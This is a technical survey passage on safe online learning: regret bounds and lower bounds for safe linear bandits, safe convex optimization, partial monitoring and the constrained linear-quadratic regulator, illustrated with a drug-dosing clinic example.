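The bound is not useful over 100 rounds. With D = 2 and G = √2 it equals 226, while even repeating the worst safe action every round gives a regret of 224. Staying at the origin gives 112. The bound drops below the regret of staying at the origin after about 410 rounds, and at a million rounds it is about 22,600, compared with 1.1 million for staying there.

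### Replacing the gradient by extra queries

A clinic doesn't observe gradients. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024) estimates them from extra measurements. In each round, the learner plays x_t and d nearby points, each shifted from x_t by a small distance δ along a different coordinate. It sees the exact cost and the exact value of g at all d + 1 points. For each function, the difference between its values at a shifted point and at x_t, divided by δ, estimates one entry of the gradient. If the functions are L-smooth, the estimated gradient is off by at most ½√d·Lδ.

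The algorithm then runs ROGD with two safeguards. It enlarges the outer set and shrinks the inner set to allow for the gradient error, and it pulls each action slightly towards the origin so that the shifted points stay safe as well. The origin must now have some slack, and the learner must know a small ball around it that is safe. The costs must be smooth too. With suitable settings, every queried point is safe and

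R_T ≤ 2DG√(d(d/4 + κ − 1)T) + 1,

where the cost of a round is the average over its d + 1 points. For fixed κ this is of order d√T. In the example with κ = 8 and two dimensions, a million rounds give a bound of about 21,900. ROGD with the smaller step size has half that.

The method works because exact values allow a tiny δ. The theorem requires δ to be at most 1/((½√d·LD + G)T), which is about 0.00000008 in this example. If each reading instead had noise of scale 0.3, as in the clinic, dividing the difference of two readings by δ would give a slope estimate with an error of about 5 million.

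A noisy learner would have to spread its points farther apart and average many readings. At spacing h, curvature biases the slope estimate by an amount of order h, while noise adds an error of about 1/(h√N) after N readings per point. The best spacing and the resulting error are both about N^{-1/4}, so estimating one slope to within a tenth takes on the order of 10,000 readings per point, ignoring constants. The √T guarantees of ROGD and its multi-point version assume d + 1 exact numbers about the constraint in every round, so they don't cover a learner that gets one noisy reading.

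### Is curvature needed at all?

The ROGD paper left open whether strong convexity could be relaxed. For exact feedback, Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps*, show that √T regret is possible without curvature. Their constraint function g only has to be convex and can have kinks. It can therefore be the maximum of several functions, so the result covers multiple constraints at once, and the safe region can be a polytope.

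The learner again sees the exact value g(x_t) and a *subgradient* s_t, which is the slope of a linear function that touches g at x_t and never rises above it. Where g is smooth, the subgradient equals the gradient. The safe region lies in a ball of radius R, the subgradients have length at most G_g, and the cost gradients have length at most G_f. Wherever g equals −ε, for some known ε, the subgradients must have length at least σ, which prevents g from flattening out near the boundary.

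Each round has two steps. The learner first takes an ordinary gradient step on the cost, from x_t to y_t. It then corrects for safety by moving to the nearest point of the half-space

g(x_t) + s_t·(x − x_t) + ρ ≤ 0,

and back into the ball of radius R if necessary. The correction is a subgradient step on g, with a step length that Polyak proposed in 1969. The number ρ is a safety margin. By convexity, the half-space contains every action with g(x) ≤ −ρ, so the correction never moves the learner away from any of them.

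The half-space also contains unsafe actions, so safety needs a further argument. Consider the distance from the learner to the region where g ≤ −ρ. A cost step adds at most ηG_f to it, and a correction shrinks it by a factor of at least 1 − ξ, where

ξ = 1 − √(1 − σ²/G_g²).

The distance therefore never exceeds ηG_f/ξ, provided the learner starts inside that region. Choosing η = ξε/(G_f G_g √T) and ρ = ε/√T makes this limit equal to ρ/G_g. Since g changes by at most G_g per unit of distance, g(x_t) is at most −ρ + ρ = 0 in every round. The regret satisfies

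R_T ≤ (G_f G_g R²/(2ξε) + G_f ξε/(2G_g) + G_f ε/σ) √T.

The last term is the regret from keeping a margin inside the boundary. As on the disc, the regret per round is proportional to the margin, but with exact readings the learner can choose a margin as small as ε/√T, so the total over T rounds grows as √T.

The condition on σ can always be met if the learner knows an action with slack b, meaning that g is −b there. By convexity, any subgradient at a point where g = −b/2 must have length at least b/(4R), so ε = b/2 and σ = b/(4R) always work. But with these values the bound can grow like 1/b³, while ROFUL's grows like 1/b. This follows from the theorem but isn't in the paper.

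| | ROGD | Multi-point ROGD | Polyak feasibility steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact data on g per round | value and gradient | d + 1 values | value and subgradient |
| Assumptions on g | smooth, strongly convex | smooth, strongly convex | convex, bounded slope, not flat near the boundary |
| Known starting action | safe | safe, with slack and a safe ball around it | safe, with slack |
| Regret | κDG√T | order d√T | order √T |

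Curvature can still improve the constant in the regret bound. On the disc of radius 0.79 from the ROGD experiment, without the extra unit-disc restriction, the Polyak method has a bound of about 123√T with the best choice of ε. ROGD's bound is 22.6√T, or 11√T with the smaller step. These are all upper bounds, so the actual regrets may compare differently.

If the learner doesn't know an action with slack, the Polyak method can start from any point in the ball, but it then guarantees safety only after on the order of log T rounds. If small violations are acceptable throughout, setting the margin to zero reduces the regret bound to RG_f√T, which is as good as the bound for a fully known constraint. The violation in each round then shrinks to order 1/√T.

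Hutchinson and Alizadeh tested the method on a square, |x₁| ≤ 0.5 and |x₂| ≤ 0.5, which has no curvature. Over 30 trials with up to 20,000 rounds, it never broke the limits. A competing method had lower regret but broke them. The experiment doesn't quite match the theorem, because the costs are 3‖x − v_t‖² with v_t drawn from the unit square, so their gradients can be longer than 8, but they set G_f = √2. The learner therefore took much longer steps than the theorem allows, and the result shows that the method can stay safe outside the proven range.

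Noise would be a more serious problem. With ε = 0.25 and a million rounds, the margin ρ is 0.00025. If readings had noise of scale 0.3, measuring g at a single point to that accuracy would take about 1.4 million readings, more than the whole horizon. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) allows noisy values, but it bounds expected regret and measures how much the learner violates the constraint, instead of requiring safety in every round. ROFUL can stay safe under noise because its limit is linear, so readings at all doses help estimate the same d unknown numbers. A general convex g can't be described by so few numbers.

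## Can a corner at the optimum make learning faster than √T?

A corner at the optimum can make learning faster than √T if the learner knows the polytope. A linear reward is highest at a vertex, and unless vertices tie for the highest reward, the best one beats every other by at least some fixed amount g. Suppose the clinic has two drugs, each with a known maximum dose of 0.7, and no toxicity limit. The region is then a square, and with θ = (0.6, 0.4) its vertices earn 0, 0.28, 0.42 and 0.70, so g = 0.28.

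A learner that picks the most favourable pair of an action and a plausible θ always plays a vertex. Its loss in a round is therefore either 0 or at least g. The loss is also at most e_t = 2β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}, twice the error bar. In a round with a loss, e_t is at least g, so the loss is at most e_t²/g. The proof of the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the squared error bars by a logarithm, which gives

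R_T ≤ 8dβ_T² log(1 + T/(λd)) / g.

Since β_T² grows like log T, the regret grows like log²T. With the constants from the earlier two-drug examples, the two kinds of bound compare as follows.

| Rounds | Bound that uses the gap | Bound without it |
|---|---|---|
| A million | 5,800 | 40,000 |
| A billion | 11,000 | 1.8 million |

Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis treated each vertex as a separate slot machine, which gives regret of order log T times the number of vertices, or 2^d for a hypercube. Methods that share information between vertices avoid this factor. *Algorithms for Linear Bandits on Polyhedral Sets* (2015) cites an early bound of order (d²/g)·log³T, and *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) improved the dependence on both d and T.

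The √T lower bounds for polytopes are consistent with the bound above, which is for one problem with a fixed gap. The lower bounds use a different problem for each horizon T, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√T.

### One drug and no direction to choose

The argument works only if the polytope has finitely many vertices and the learner knows them. When one side is an unknown constraint, the learner can locate that side only to within about 1/√t after t rounds, and the vertices on it are just as uncertain.

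A single drug is enough to show the effect. Doses run from 0 to 2, the reward equals the dose, and the limit is a·x ≤ 1, where a is either 1 or 1 + ε. The best dose is 1 if a = 1 and about 1 − ε if a = 1 + ε. The other endpoints are much worse, since a dose of 0 earns almost 1 less and a dose of 2 exceeds the limit by at least 1. There is only one direction, and the clinic knows that a higher dose is better up to the limit.

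At a dose near 1, the two values of a give average toxicity readings that differ by about ε. Telling them apart takes about 1/ε² readings. Until then, a safe learner has to stay at or below 1/(1 + ε), and if a is really 1 it loses about ε per round. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants:

| ε | Rounds needed to tell | Loss per round | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
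| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | more than the horizon | 0.0001 | 100 |

The worst case is ε = 1/√T, with a total of √T.

To make this exact, suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ρ, and the learner is safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ for either value of a. If a = 1 + ε, the probability that it ever gives a dose above 1/(1 + ε) is at most δ. Until it gives such a dose, its readings look almost the same under both values. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how well data can separate two hypotheses, implies that the probability of ever giving such a dose differs between the two cases by at most ε√T/(2ρ). With ε = ρ/√T, the difference is at most 1/2. So if a = 1, the learner has probability at least 1/2 − δ of never going above 1/(1 + ε), and its regret is then almost ρ√T. For ρ = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and a million patients, regret is about 300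 with probability at least 45%.

The a = 1 problem stays fixed as the horizon grows, while the alternative moves closer to it. Even if the learner never faces the alternative, it must stay safe in case the alternative is true. Per-round safety therefore makes √T regret unavoidable on this fixed problem, despite its large gaps.

### The same barrier when violations are allowed

The calculation above is a strict-safety version of an argument in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024), which lets the learner break the limit but penalizes it for doing so. The paper tracks the total reward lost across rounds and, separately, the total amount by which each round's action exceeds the limit it violates most. Neither total can decrease, so good rounds cannot make up for bad ones.

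A problem is *well separated* with gap g if every vertex of the true safe region and of the known outer region, except the best action, either earns at least g less than the best action or breaks a limit by at least g. A learner that knew all these vertices could keep both totals at order log²T/g.

In the construction, doses range from 0 to 1, the reward equals the dose, and the toxicity limit is 1/4. Toxicity per unit of dose is (1 + κ)/2 in one problem and (1 − κ)/2 in the other, with κ at most 1/4. The best doses are 1/(2(1 + κ)) and 1/(2(1 − κ)), respectively, both near one half. Both problems are well separated with a gap of 1/8, however small κ is.

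If the drug is the more toxic one, every dose at or above the midpoint between the two best doses breaks the limit by at least κ/4. If it is the less toxic one, every dose below the midpoint loses at least κ/2 in reward. With κ = 1/√T and unit noise, T readings cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. Gangrade and colleagues conclude that in one of them, the expected lost reward or the expected violation is at least √T/64. The constant is small, so the bound is only about 16 for a million rounds, but no algorithm can improve the exponent. The example also works in any number of dimensions, for instance inside a very thin box.

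*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022), an earlier version of this work, points out that the result also applies to methods with hard safety. These methods have no violations, so the whole √T has to appear as regret. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) uses the same two errors in a different model, where overly pessimistic beliefs lead to regret and overly optimistic ones to violations. The difficulty also appears when the goal is only to find the best safe policy. *Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu) shows that identifying this policy exactly is statistically unstable when the linear constraints are unknown.

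### Moving the cost from regret to violations

The lower bound does not rule out keeping one of the two totals small. Gangrade and colleagues show that lost reward can be kept small with a method called DOSS (doubly-optimistic safe selection). In each round, DOSS plays the action in the optimistic set with the highest plausible reward. ROFUL chooses an action the same way but shortens it before playing it.

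After about 1,600 patients in the one-drug clinic, where the reward equals the dose and the estimated toxicity of 0.8 happens to be exact, the two methods would do the following.

| | Dose | Toxicity (limit 0.6) | Reward lost against the best dose, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROFUL | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0.083 |
| DOSS | 0.857 | 0.686 | 0 |

DOSS gives too much instead of too little. The overdose shrinks like 1/√t, so the violations add up to order √T.

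With several drugs, DOSS also has to find the right vertex. Since DOSS can't list the vertices, Gangrade and colleagues track which sides meet at the action it plays. In d dimensions, a vertex is a point where d sides meet, and each DOSS action is a point where d plausible sides meet. There are only finitely many ways to choose d sides, even when their positions are uncertain.

Their example is to maximize x₁ + 2x₂, with known limits x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0, and an unknown limit that is really x₂ ≤ 1/2. The best action is (1, 1/2), with reward 2. The unknown side also meets the line x₁ = x₂ at (1/2, 1/2), where the reward is 3/2. If the unknown side could be off by e, that point could slide up to (1/2 + e, 1/2 + e), with reward 3/2 + 3e. Allowing another e for the error in the reward estimate, DOSS would prefer it to the best vertex only if

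3/2 + 3e ≥ 2 − e,

so e must be at least 1/8. The point (1, 1), where two known sides meet, breaks the limit by 1/2, so DOSS can play it only if e is at least 1/2. The smallest such threshold over all wrong combinations is the gap Γ of the problem, here 1/8.

DOSS therefore uses a wrong combination only when its error is at least Γ, which happens in at most order d²log²T/Γ² rounds. Under a mild condition on the sides that meet at x*, DOSS earns at least as much as x* when it uses the right combination. The lost reward is thus of order d²log²T/Γ, and the violations are of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. DOSS doesn't need a known safe action either.

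However, most of the actions DOSS takes can be unsafe. Once it has found the right sides, any action that earns more than x* must break a limit. In a simulation of the example above with 10,000 rounds, DOSS lost close to zero reward on average, although a few runs lost about 100. Its violations added up to about 800, an average of 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5. Safe-LTS, which stays safe, lost about 3,000 in reward over the same number of rounds. A clinic that must protect every patient can't use DOSS, but other applications might accept 800 units of excess toxicity to avoid losing 3,000 units of benefit.

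The violations also become polylogarithmic in some cases:

- **Small violations are harmless.** If only violations above a tolerance τ count, their total is of order d²log²T/τ. DOSS doesn't need to know τ.
- **The constraint parameters lie on a known finite grid.** The limit then has only finitely many possible positions, and the learner can eventually rule out all the wrong ones.
- **The list of actions is finite.** The learner only has to decide whether each action is safe, without locating a boundary.

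*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proves that, for a finite list of actions, the number of unsafe plays grows only like log T. If the learner may instead choose a probability distribution over the list and has to satisfy hard constraints, *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) proves a lower bound on regret that grows like √T.

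DOSS requires a lot of computation. A relaxed version solves (2d)^{U+1} convex programs per round when there are U unknown limits, which is 16 programs for two drugs and one limit, but 64 million for ten drugs and five limits. Gangrade and Saligrama's randomized method, R-COLTS, needs less computation and also works without a known safe action, but its guarantee is of order √(d³T) for both regret and violations.

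### What a reward gap gives ROFUL

Under per-round safety, a gap can still help the learner choose a direction. Hutchinson and colleagues define a *reward gap*, written Δ_R here, as the smallest amount by which x* beats any safe action in a different direction:

Δ_R = inf θ·(x* − x), over safe actions x that are not positive multiples of x*.

This is a difference in reward, whereas the safety gap and the shrinkage margin, which earlier sections wrote as Δ, are amounts of room under a constraint.

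A positive Δ_R is a strong requirement. In a solid polytope, some safe actions in slightly different directions earn almost as much as x*, so Δ_R is zero even at a sharp vertex. The gap is positive only if the best direction is isolated, as in the example with three products. There, the best safe doses earn 0.464 for the mixture, 0.450 for drug 1 and 0.400 for drug 2, so Δ_R is about 0.014.

When Δ_R is positive, Hutchinson and colleagues prove that ROFUL picks a wrong direction at most

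B = 32S²β_T²d log(1 + T/(λd)) / (b²Δ_R²)

times, with high probability. To see why, replace the chosen action by the longest dose that is truly safe in its direction. The loss that remains comes only from the choice of direction. It is 0 for the right direction and at least Δ_R for any other, and it is at most 4S/b times the error bar at the played action. The squaring step from the known polytope then applies without change.

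The count grows only like log²T, but the constants are large. For the three products, with the constants used before, B is about 97 million at a horizon of a million patients, so the bound is uninformative. At a billion patients, B is about 184 million, or 18% of the trial.

A modified algorithm, PD-ROFUL (problem-dependent ROFUL), uses this count directly. It runs ROFUL until it has played some direction more than B times. That direction must be the right one, because all the wrong ones together account for at most B rounds. This phase lasts at most 2B + 1 rounds. The learner then starts again with a single question, which is how far to go in that direction. Up to logarithms, the regret is of order

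d²/(b²Δ_R) + √T/b.

For a fixed gap, the dimension d drops out of the leading term. Suppose there are ten separate drugs, the best one has a reward 0.2 higher than any other, and the other constants are as before. With a billion patients, the regret bound is about 6 million for PD-ROFUL and 23 million for ordinary ROFUL. With a million patients, PD-ROFUL's first phase would never end. The learner also has to know Δ_R, or a positive lower bound on it, in advance to compute B.

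The √T term comes from the problem rather than the algorithm. After the first phase, PD-ROFUL still has to solve the one-drug problem, where the lower bound applies if the best dose lies on the unknown limit. A reward gap makes the learner choose a wrong direction less often, but it doesn't make the limit easier to locate.

### Fewer dimensions without a gap

Safe-PE, the phased method for action sets made of k line segments from the origin, reduces the factor d in ROFUL's bound to √d without requiring a reward gap.

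The saving comes from a smaller confidence radius. ROFUL's error bars hold for every direction in space at once, which makes β_T grow like √d. With k segments, the learner needs valid error bars for only k directions, because an error bar for one dose scales to every other dose on the same segment. Safe-PE also fixes the actions of each phase before seeing that phase's readings, so ordinary concentration bounds for independent noise apply. For J phases, the radius is

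β = ρ√(2 log(4kJ/δ)) + √λ S.

With ten drugs and a million patients, this is about 2.3, while ROFUL's radius is about 5.0.

Safe-PE's regret bound depends on the number of segments, k, only through its logarithm, but k can be large. If the segments point to the corners of a hypercube, k = 2^d and the regret is again of order d√T. The bound also has a large constant, 5(24S²/b² + 10). With b = 0.6 and one segment per drug, it would drop below ROFUL's bound only with more than 15,000 drugs.

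### When the best dose leaves slack

The best regret guarantee for both Safe-PE and PD-ROFUL is √T, and the lower bound explains this when x* lies on the unknown limit. If x* also has a positive safety gap, the learner no longer has to find the limit exactly, and ROFUL's regret is polylogarithmic for finitely many segments. This follows from the proofs above, although Hutchinson and colleagues don't state it.

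When ROFUL chooses the right direction, its target is the full known dose x*. ROFUL shortens that dose only while twice the error bar at x* exceeds the slack. The error bar is therefore above a fixed size in each of these rounds, so the squaring step bounds the total loss from shortening by a multiple of log²T. ROFUL chooses wrong directions in only a polylogarithmic number of rounds.

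## Is T^{2/3} ever unavoidable?

Regret of order T^{2/3} is unavoidable in the model that Safe-LUCB was built for, where the learner sees only its losses and has to infer the limit from them. When the best action lies on the limit and its losses carry no information about where the limit is, the learner has to play worse actions to find it. The calculation below shows that this can force regret of order T^{2/3} on every safe learner, which settles the question that Amani and colleagues left open. It uses standard tools and does not come from a published paper.

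### What the published lower bounds cover

No published theorem seems to give a T^{2/3} lower bound under per-round safety when the known safe action has a fixed amount of slack. The existing results describe what happens as that slack shrinks. For linear bandits, *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

max(d√T, (1 − r₀)/m²),

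where r₀ is the reward of the known safe action and m is its slack. Take r₀ = 0.5 and ignore constants. The term with m is 50 for a slack of 0.1, 5,000 for 0.01 and 500,000 for 0.001. For any fixed slack it stays constant while √T grows, so it reaches the order of T^{2/3} only if the slack shrinks with the horizon like T^{-1/3}. The paper's own example has an even smaller slack, of order T^{-3/8}, and the regret is then at least of order T^{3/4}. Whether the square on m is necessary remains open.

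Other lower bounds have a similar form. For reinforcement learning, *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) finds an inverse-square term that also grows with episode length. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* proves a bound proportional to min(T, 1/m) for a learner with quantum feedback, even if the learner knows m exactly. In *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, a smaller slack increases the constant multiplying √T but doesn't change the exponent.

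In the example that follows, the known safe action has plenty of slack, so the slower rate has a different cause.

### An optimum that gives no information about its limit

In Safe-LUCB's model, playing x produces a loss reading with mean μ·x, and x is safe if μ·Bx ≤ c. Let the known action set be the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ c, with c at most 1. The loss vector is μ = (−1, s), and the learner doesn't know whether s is 0 or a small positive number ε. The known matrix B turns x into (−x₁, x₁), so

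μ·Bx = x₁ + s·x₁ = (1 + s)x₁,

and the safety limit reads (1 + s)x₁ ≤ c. This problem satisfies all the assumptions of Amani and colleagues.

If s = 0, the mean loss is −x₁ and every action in the diamond is safe. The best action is the tip (c, 0), which lies on the limit. If s = ε, the limit moves to x₁ ≤ c/(1 + ε) and the tip is unsafe. But the mean loss at the tip is −c in both cases, so no number of readings there would give information about s.

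To learn s, the learner has to move x₂ away from zero. When s = 0, an action loses c − x₁ compared with the tip, and the shape of the diamond implies

c − x₁ ≥ |x₂| ≥ x₂²/c.

A safe learner can therefore either stay at or below c/(1 + ε) and lose about cε per round, or incur regret to gather information about s until it can rule out s = ε.

### The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

*Relative entropy* measures how much the data would differ under the two values of s. When the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ρ, each reading contributes the squared difference between its two possible means, divided by 2ρ². Here the means differ by εx₂. Write R for the learner's expected regret when s = 0. The total relative entropy is then

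D = (ε²/2ρ²) · E[Σ x₂²] ≤ cε²R / (2ρ²),

because each x₂² is at most c times the loss in that round. A learner with low regret therefore has little information about s.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns this into a lower bound on error probabilities. For any event that depends on the data, the probability that it happens under one hypothesis plus the probability that it does not happen under the other is at least ½e^{−D}. A reliable test would make both probabilities small, which is possible only if D is large. Pinsker's inequality, which gave the √T bound for the one-drug clinic, becomes vacuous once D exceeds 2, whereas the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is always positive.

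The relevant event is that the learner at some point plays an action with x₁ above c/(1 + ε). If s = ε, this breaks the limit, so its probability is at most δ. If s = 0, the inequality therefore gives

probability of never going above c/(1 + ε) ≥ ½e^{−D} − δ.

A learner that never goes above this value loses at least cε/(1 + ε) in every round.

For a million rounds, with c = 0.6, ρ = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, R is at least 1,500. If R were below 1,500, then D would be below 1/2, and with s = 0 the learner would stay cautious throughout with probability at least 0.303 − 0.05 = 0.253. Staying cautious for all million rounds gives a regret of 5,941, so the expected regret would be at least 1,504, which contradicts the assumption.

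Other values of ε make one of the two options cheap.

| ε | Cost of staying cautious for a million rounds | Least cost of bringing D to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55,000 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 5,900 | 1,500 |
| 0.001 | 600 | 150,000 |

Caution costs order εT and information costs order 1/ε². With ε = T^{-1/3}, both are of order T^{2/3}. For the constants above and at least half a million rounds, the same steps give

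R ≥ 0.15 · T^{2/3}.

At a billion rounds this is 150,000, almost five times √T. The learner incurs this regret on a fixed problem, s = 0, as in the one-drug clinic. Only the alternative problem changes with the horizon, moving closer to s = 0 as the horizon grows.

Up to logarithmic factors, the rate matches Safe-LUCB's guarantee. If s is the only unknown in this example, a simple explore-first learner can play (0, c) for N rounds, estimate s, and then move as far towards the tip as a margin of two standard errors allows. Its expected regret is about 0.6(N + T/√N). For a million rounds with the best N, this is about 11,000, which is within a factor of eight of the lower bound.

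### A disc is no easier, but a flat side can be

Curvature doesn't remove the T^{2/3} rate here. If a disc of radius c replaces the diamond and everything else stays the same, the best action for s = 0 is still (c, 0). Moving x₂ by h now adds at least h²/(2c) to the regret, so gaining information adds less regret than on the diamond when h is small. But the added regret is still at least proportional to the information gained, so the same argument works with a constant of 0.11 instead of 0.15.

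In the square |x₁| ≤ c, |x₂| ≤ c, every action on the side x₁ = c is equally good when s = 0. The learner can therefore set x₂ to c or −c without losing reward, whatever value of x₁ it has certified. Its error in estimating s then shrinks like 1/√t while it stays close to the best reward, and the losses from caution add up to order √T rather than T^{2/3}.

The rounded square x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ ≤ c⁴ lies between the disc and the square. Moving x₂ by h adds about h⁴/(4c³) to the regret, so doing this in every round adds about Th⁴ in total. The estimation error after t rounds is about 1/(h√t), and staying far enough inside the boundary to allow for it adds about √T/h. Choosing h = T^{-1/10} balances the two terms at T^{3/5}. The lower-bound argument gives the same exponent, because Cauchy–Schwarz bounds Σx₂² by √(T·Σx₂⁴).

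| Known action set | Cost of moving x₂ by a small h | Order of regret when s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | h | T^{2/3} |
| Disc | h²/(2c) | T^{2/3} |
| Rounded square | h⁴/(4c³) | T^{3/5} |
| Square | 0 | T^{1/2} |

For explore-first methods on a known set without a safety limit, the disc had the best exponent and the flat side the worst. Here the order is reversed because the learner can collect information by moving along a flat side without adding regret.

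This doesn't guarantee √T regret for every square. The diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees, and its regret is of order T^{2/3}. The regret rate depends on how the set lies relative to the loss and the limit, and in particular on whether some nearly optimal actions differ in the direction that the learner needs to measure.

### When the learner reads the constraint directly

Suppose the learner on the diamond also gets a noisy reading of (1 + s)x₁ in each round. Near the tip, the mean of this reading differs by about cε between the two hypotheses, so cautious play already provides information about s.

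With ε = 0.01 and the earlier constants, D reaches 1/2 after about 2,500 informative readings in either model. If the learner sees only losses, it gets these readings with the least regret by playing (0, c) or (0, −c), which adds 0.6 per round and 1,500 in total. If it also sees constraint readings, it can collect the informative readings at x₁ = c/(1 + ε), which adds about 0.006 per round and about 15 in total. The lower bound then falls to order √T, which ROFUL attains.

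ROFUL's proof also depends on this, because Hutchinson and colleagues bound the entire loss in each round, including the loss from staying safe, by the error bar at the action the learner plays.

Observed rewards can serve the same purpose when the limit is on the reward itself. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) requires the expected reward of every action to stay above a known threshold. Its algorithm mixes known safe actions with exploratory ones and has expected regret of order √T·log T.

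### The same split in partial monitoring

*Partial monitoring* is the theory of repeated choice when the feedback may differ from the reward. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) study a linear version in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making*. Action a has mean reward φ_a·θ, but the learner doesn't see this and instead observes M_aθ plus noise. The learner knows the vector φ_a and the matrix M_a for every action, but not θ. An ordinary linear bandit is the case where the observation is the mean reward plus noise.

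Two conditions determine how hard such a problem is:

- A problem is *globally observable* if the learner can estimate the reward difference between any two potentially optimal actions by combining readings from all actions.
- It is *locally observable* if, however far the learner has narrowed down θ, it can estimate the differences among the actions that might still be best by playing only those actions.

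In symbols, φ_a − φ_b must lie in the span of the rows of the matrices M_c. The global condition allows every action c, and the local condition allows only actions that are still plausibly optimal. With finitely many actions, only four worst-case rates are possible, up to logarithmic factors.

| Type of problem | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| One action is best for every θ | 0 |
| Locally observable | √T |
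| Globally but not locally observable | T^{2/3} |
| Not globally observable | T |

Regret can grow as T^{2/3} when a learner compares products in pairs, as in a problem with restricted comparisons that Kirschner and colleagues describe. In each round the learner picks two products, earns the value of both and sees only a noisy reading of the difference between them. Suppose it can pair A with B and B with C, but not A with C. It can also pair a product with itself, which reveals nothing. When A and C are both better than B, the learner can find out which is best only by playing pairs that include B, and these earn less than pairing the best product with itself.

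These rates don't require random noise. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification of finite problems in which an adversary chooses the outcomes by proving the missing upper bound for locally observable problems. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, obtain the same √T and T^{2/3} rates when an adversary picks a new loss vector each round. They also cite Lattimore's result that, with infinitely many outcomes, every exponent between 1/2 and 1 occurs in some problem.

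The diamond calculation follows the lower-bound proof in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, by Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020). Their proof starts from a θ at which two actions tie. It shifts θ by T^{-1/3} in either direction along a line chosen so that playing optimal actions gives no information about the shift, and applies the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. On the diamond, a safety violation takes the place of choosing the wrong action.

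Without its safety limit, the diamond problem would be an ordinary linear bandit. All such bandits are locally observable, because readings at two actions reveal the difference in their losses. The unknown s would then affect the loss only at actions whose readings reveal it. With the limit, s also matters at the tip, where the readings don't reveal it. The comparison with locally observable problems is an analogy, since the classification theorem assumes a finite list of actions that are all permitted.

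With infinitely many actions, the two conditions no longer determine the rate. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause proved in 2020 that a globally observable problem has √T regret if its action set is smooth and curved everywhere, like a disc. On such a set, an error in θ increases regret by only about the square of the error, whereas in the safe problem on the disc, an error in the position of the limit increases regret by the full size of the error. A full classification for infinite action sets is still open.

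Partial monitoring also shows that optimism can fail, because an optimistic learner never plays an action that looks bad just to gain information. On the diamond, a learner with error e stays at about x₁ = c(1 − e), where it can move x₂ by at most ce before reaching the sides. The information per round then shrinks like e², so the error falls only like t^{-1/4} and the regret is of order T^{3/4}. Making a few large moves in x₂ is more efficient than making many small ones.

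Information-directed sampling, the method of Kirschner and colleagues, makes such moves on purpose. In each round it picks a random mix of actions that minimizes

(expected loss)² / (expected information gain),

both computed from the current estimates. Their proof compares this choice with a simple mix that usually plays the action with the best estimated reward and occasionally the most informative one. The method attains the best possible rate in all four classes, up to logarithms, but it doesn't enforce an unknown safety limit.

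Safe learning has a counterpart to problems that are not globally observable. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* describes cases where a learner can never use measurements from inside the initial safe set to establish that an action outside it is safe. If the best action in that set is worse than x* by a fixed amount, a learner that must stay safe loses at least that amount every round, so its regret grows linearly in T.

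### The constrained linear-quadratic regulator

In control problems, the system itself can supply the exploration. Consider a controller that heats or cools a room to keep it near a target temperature. The state z_t is the deviation from the target, u_t is the input, and

z_{t+1} = F z_t + G u_t + w_t,

where w_t is a random disturbance and the learner doesn't know F and G. The cost is quadratic in the state and the input. If F and G are known and there are no limits, the best controller is linear, u = −Kz, which is the *linear-quadratic regulator*. The constrained version also requires the temperature to stay within limits at every step. Two earlier safe methods, by Dean and colleagues in 2019 and Li and colleagues in 2021, had guarantees of order T^{2/3} for bounded disturbances.

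A linear controller can be uninformative in much the same way as the tip of the diamond. With u = −Kz, the next state is (F − GK)z plus noise, so in one dimension we can estimate F − GK from the data but not F and G separately.

*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) shows that the limit itself can solve this problem. The paper studies the one-dimensional case and requires the expected next state, Fz + Gu, to stay between two known bounds. Its benchmark is the best *truncated* linear controller. This controller uses u = −Kz unless the expected next state would cross a bound, and then it uses the input that puts that state exactly on the bound.

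For example, suppose F = G = 1, K = 0.5, and the upper bound is 1. At z = 1 the controller uses u = −0.5. At z = 4 the linear rule would give an expected state of 2, which exceeds the bound, so the controller uses u = −3 instead. The average next states are F − 0.5G and 4F − 3G, which together determine F and G.

Schiffer and Janson prove that the limit either affects the controller enough to speed up learning or matters so little that the problem is nearly unconstrained. In both cases their algorithm has √T regret up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound without constraints. In an earlier paper, they proved a regret bound of T^{2/3} in general and √T only when the disturbances could be large enough.

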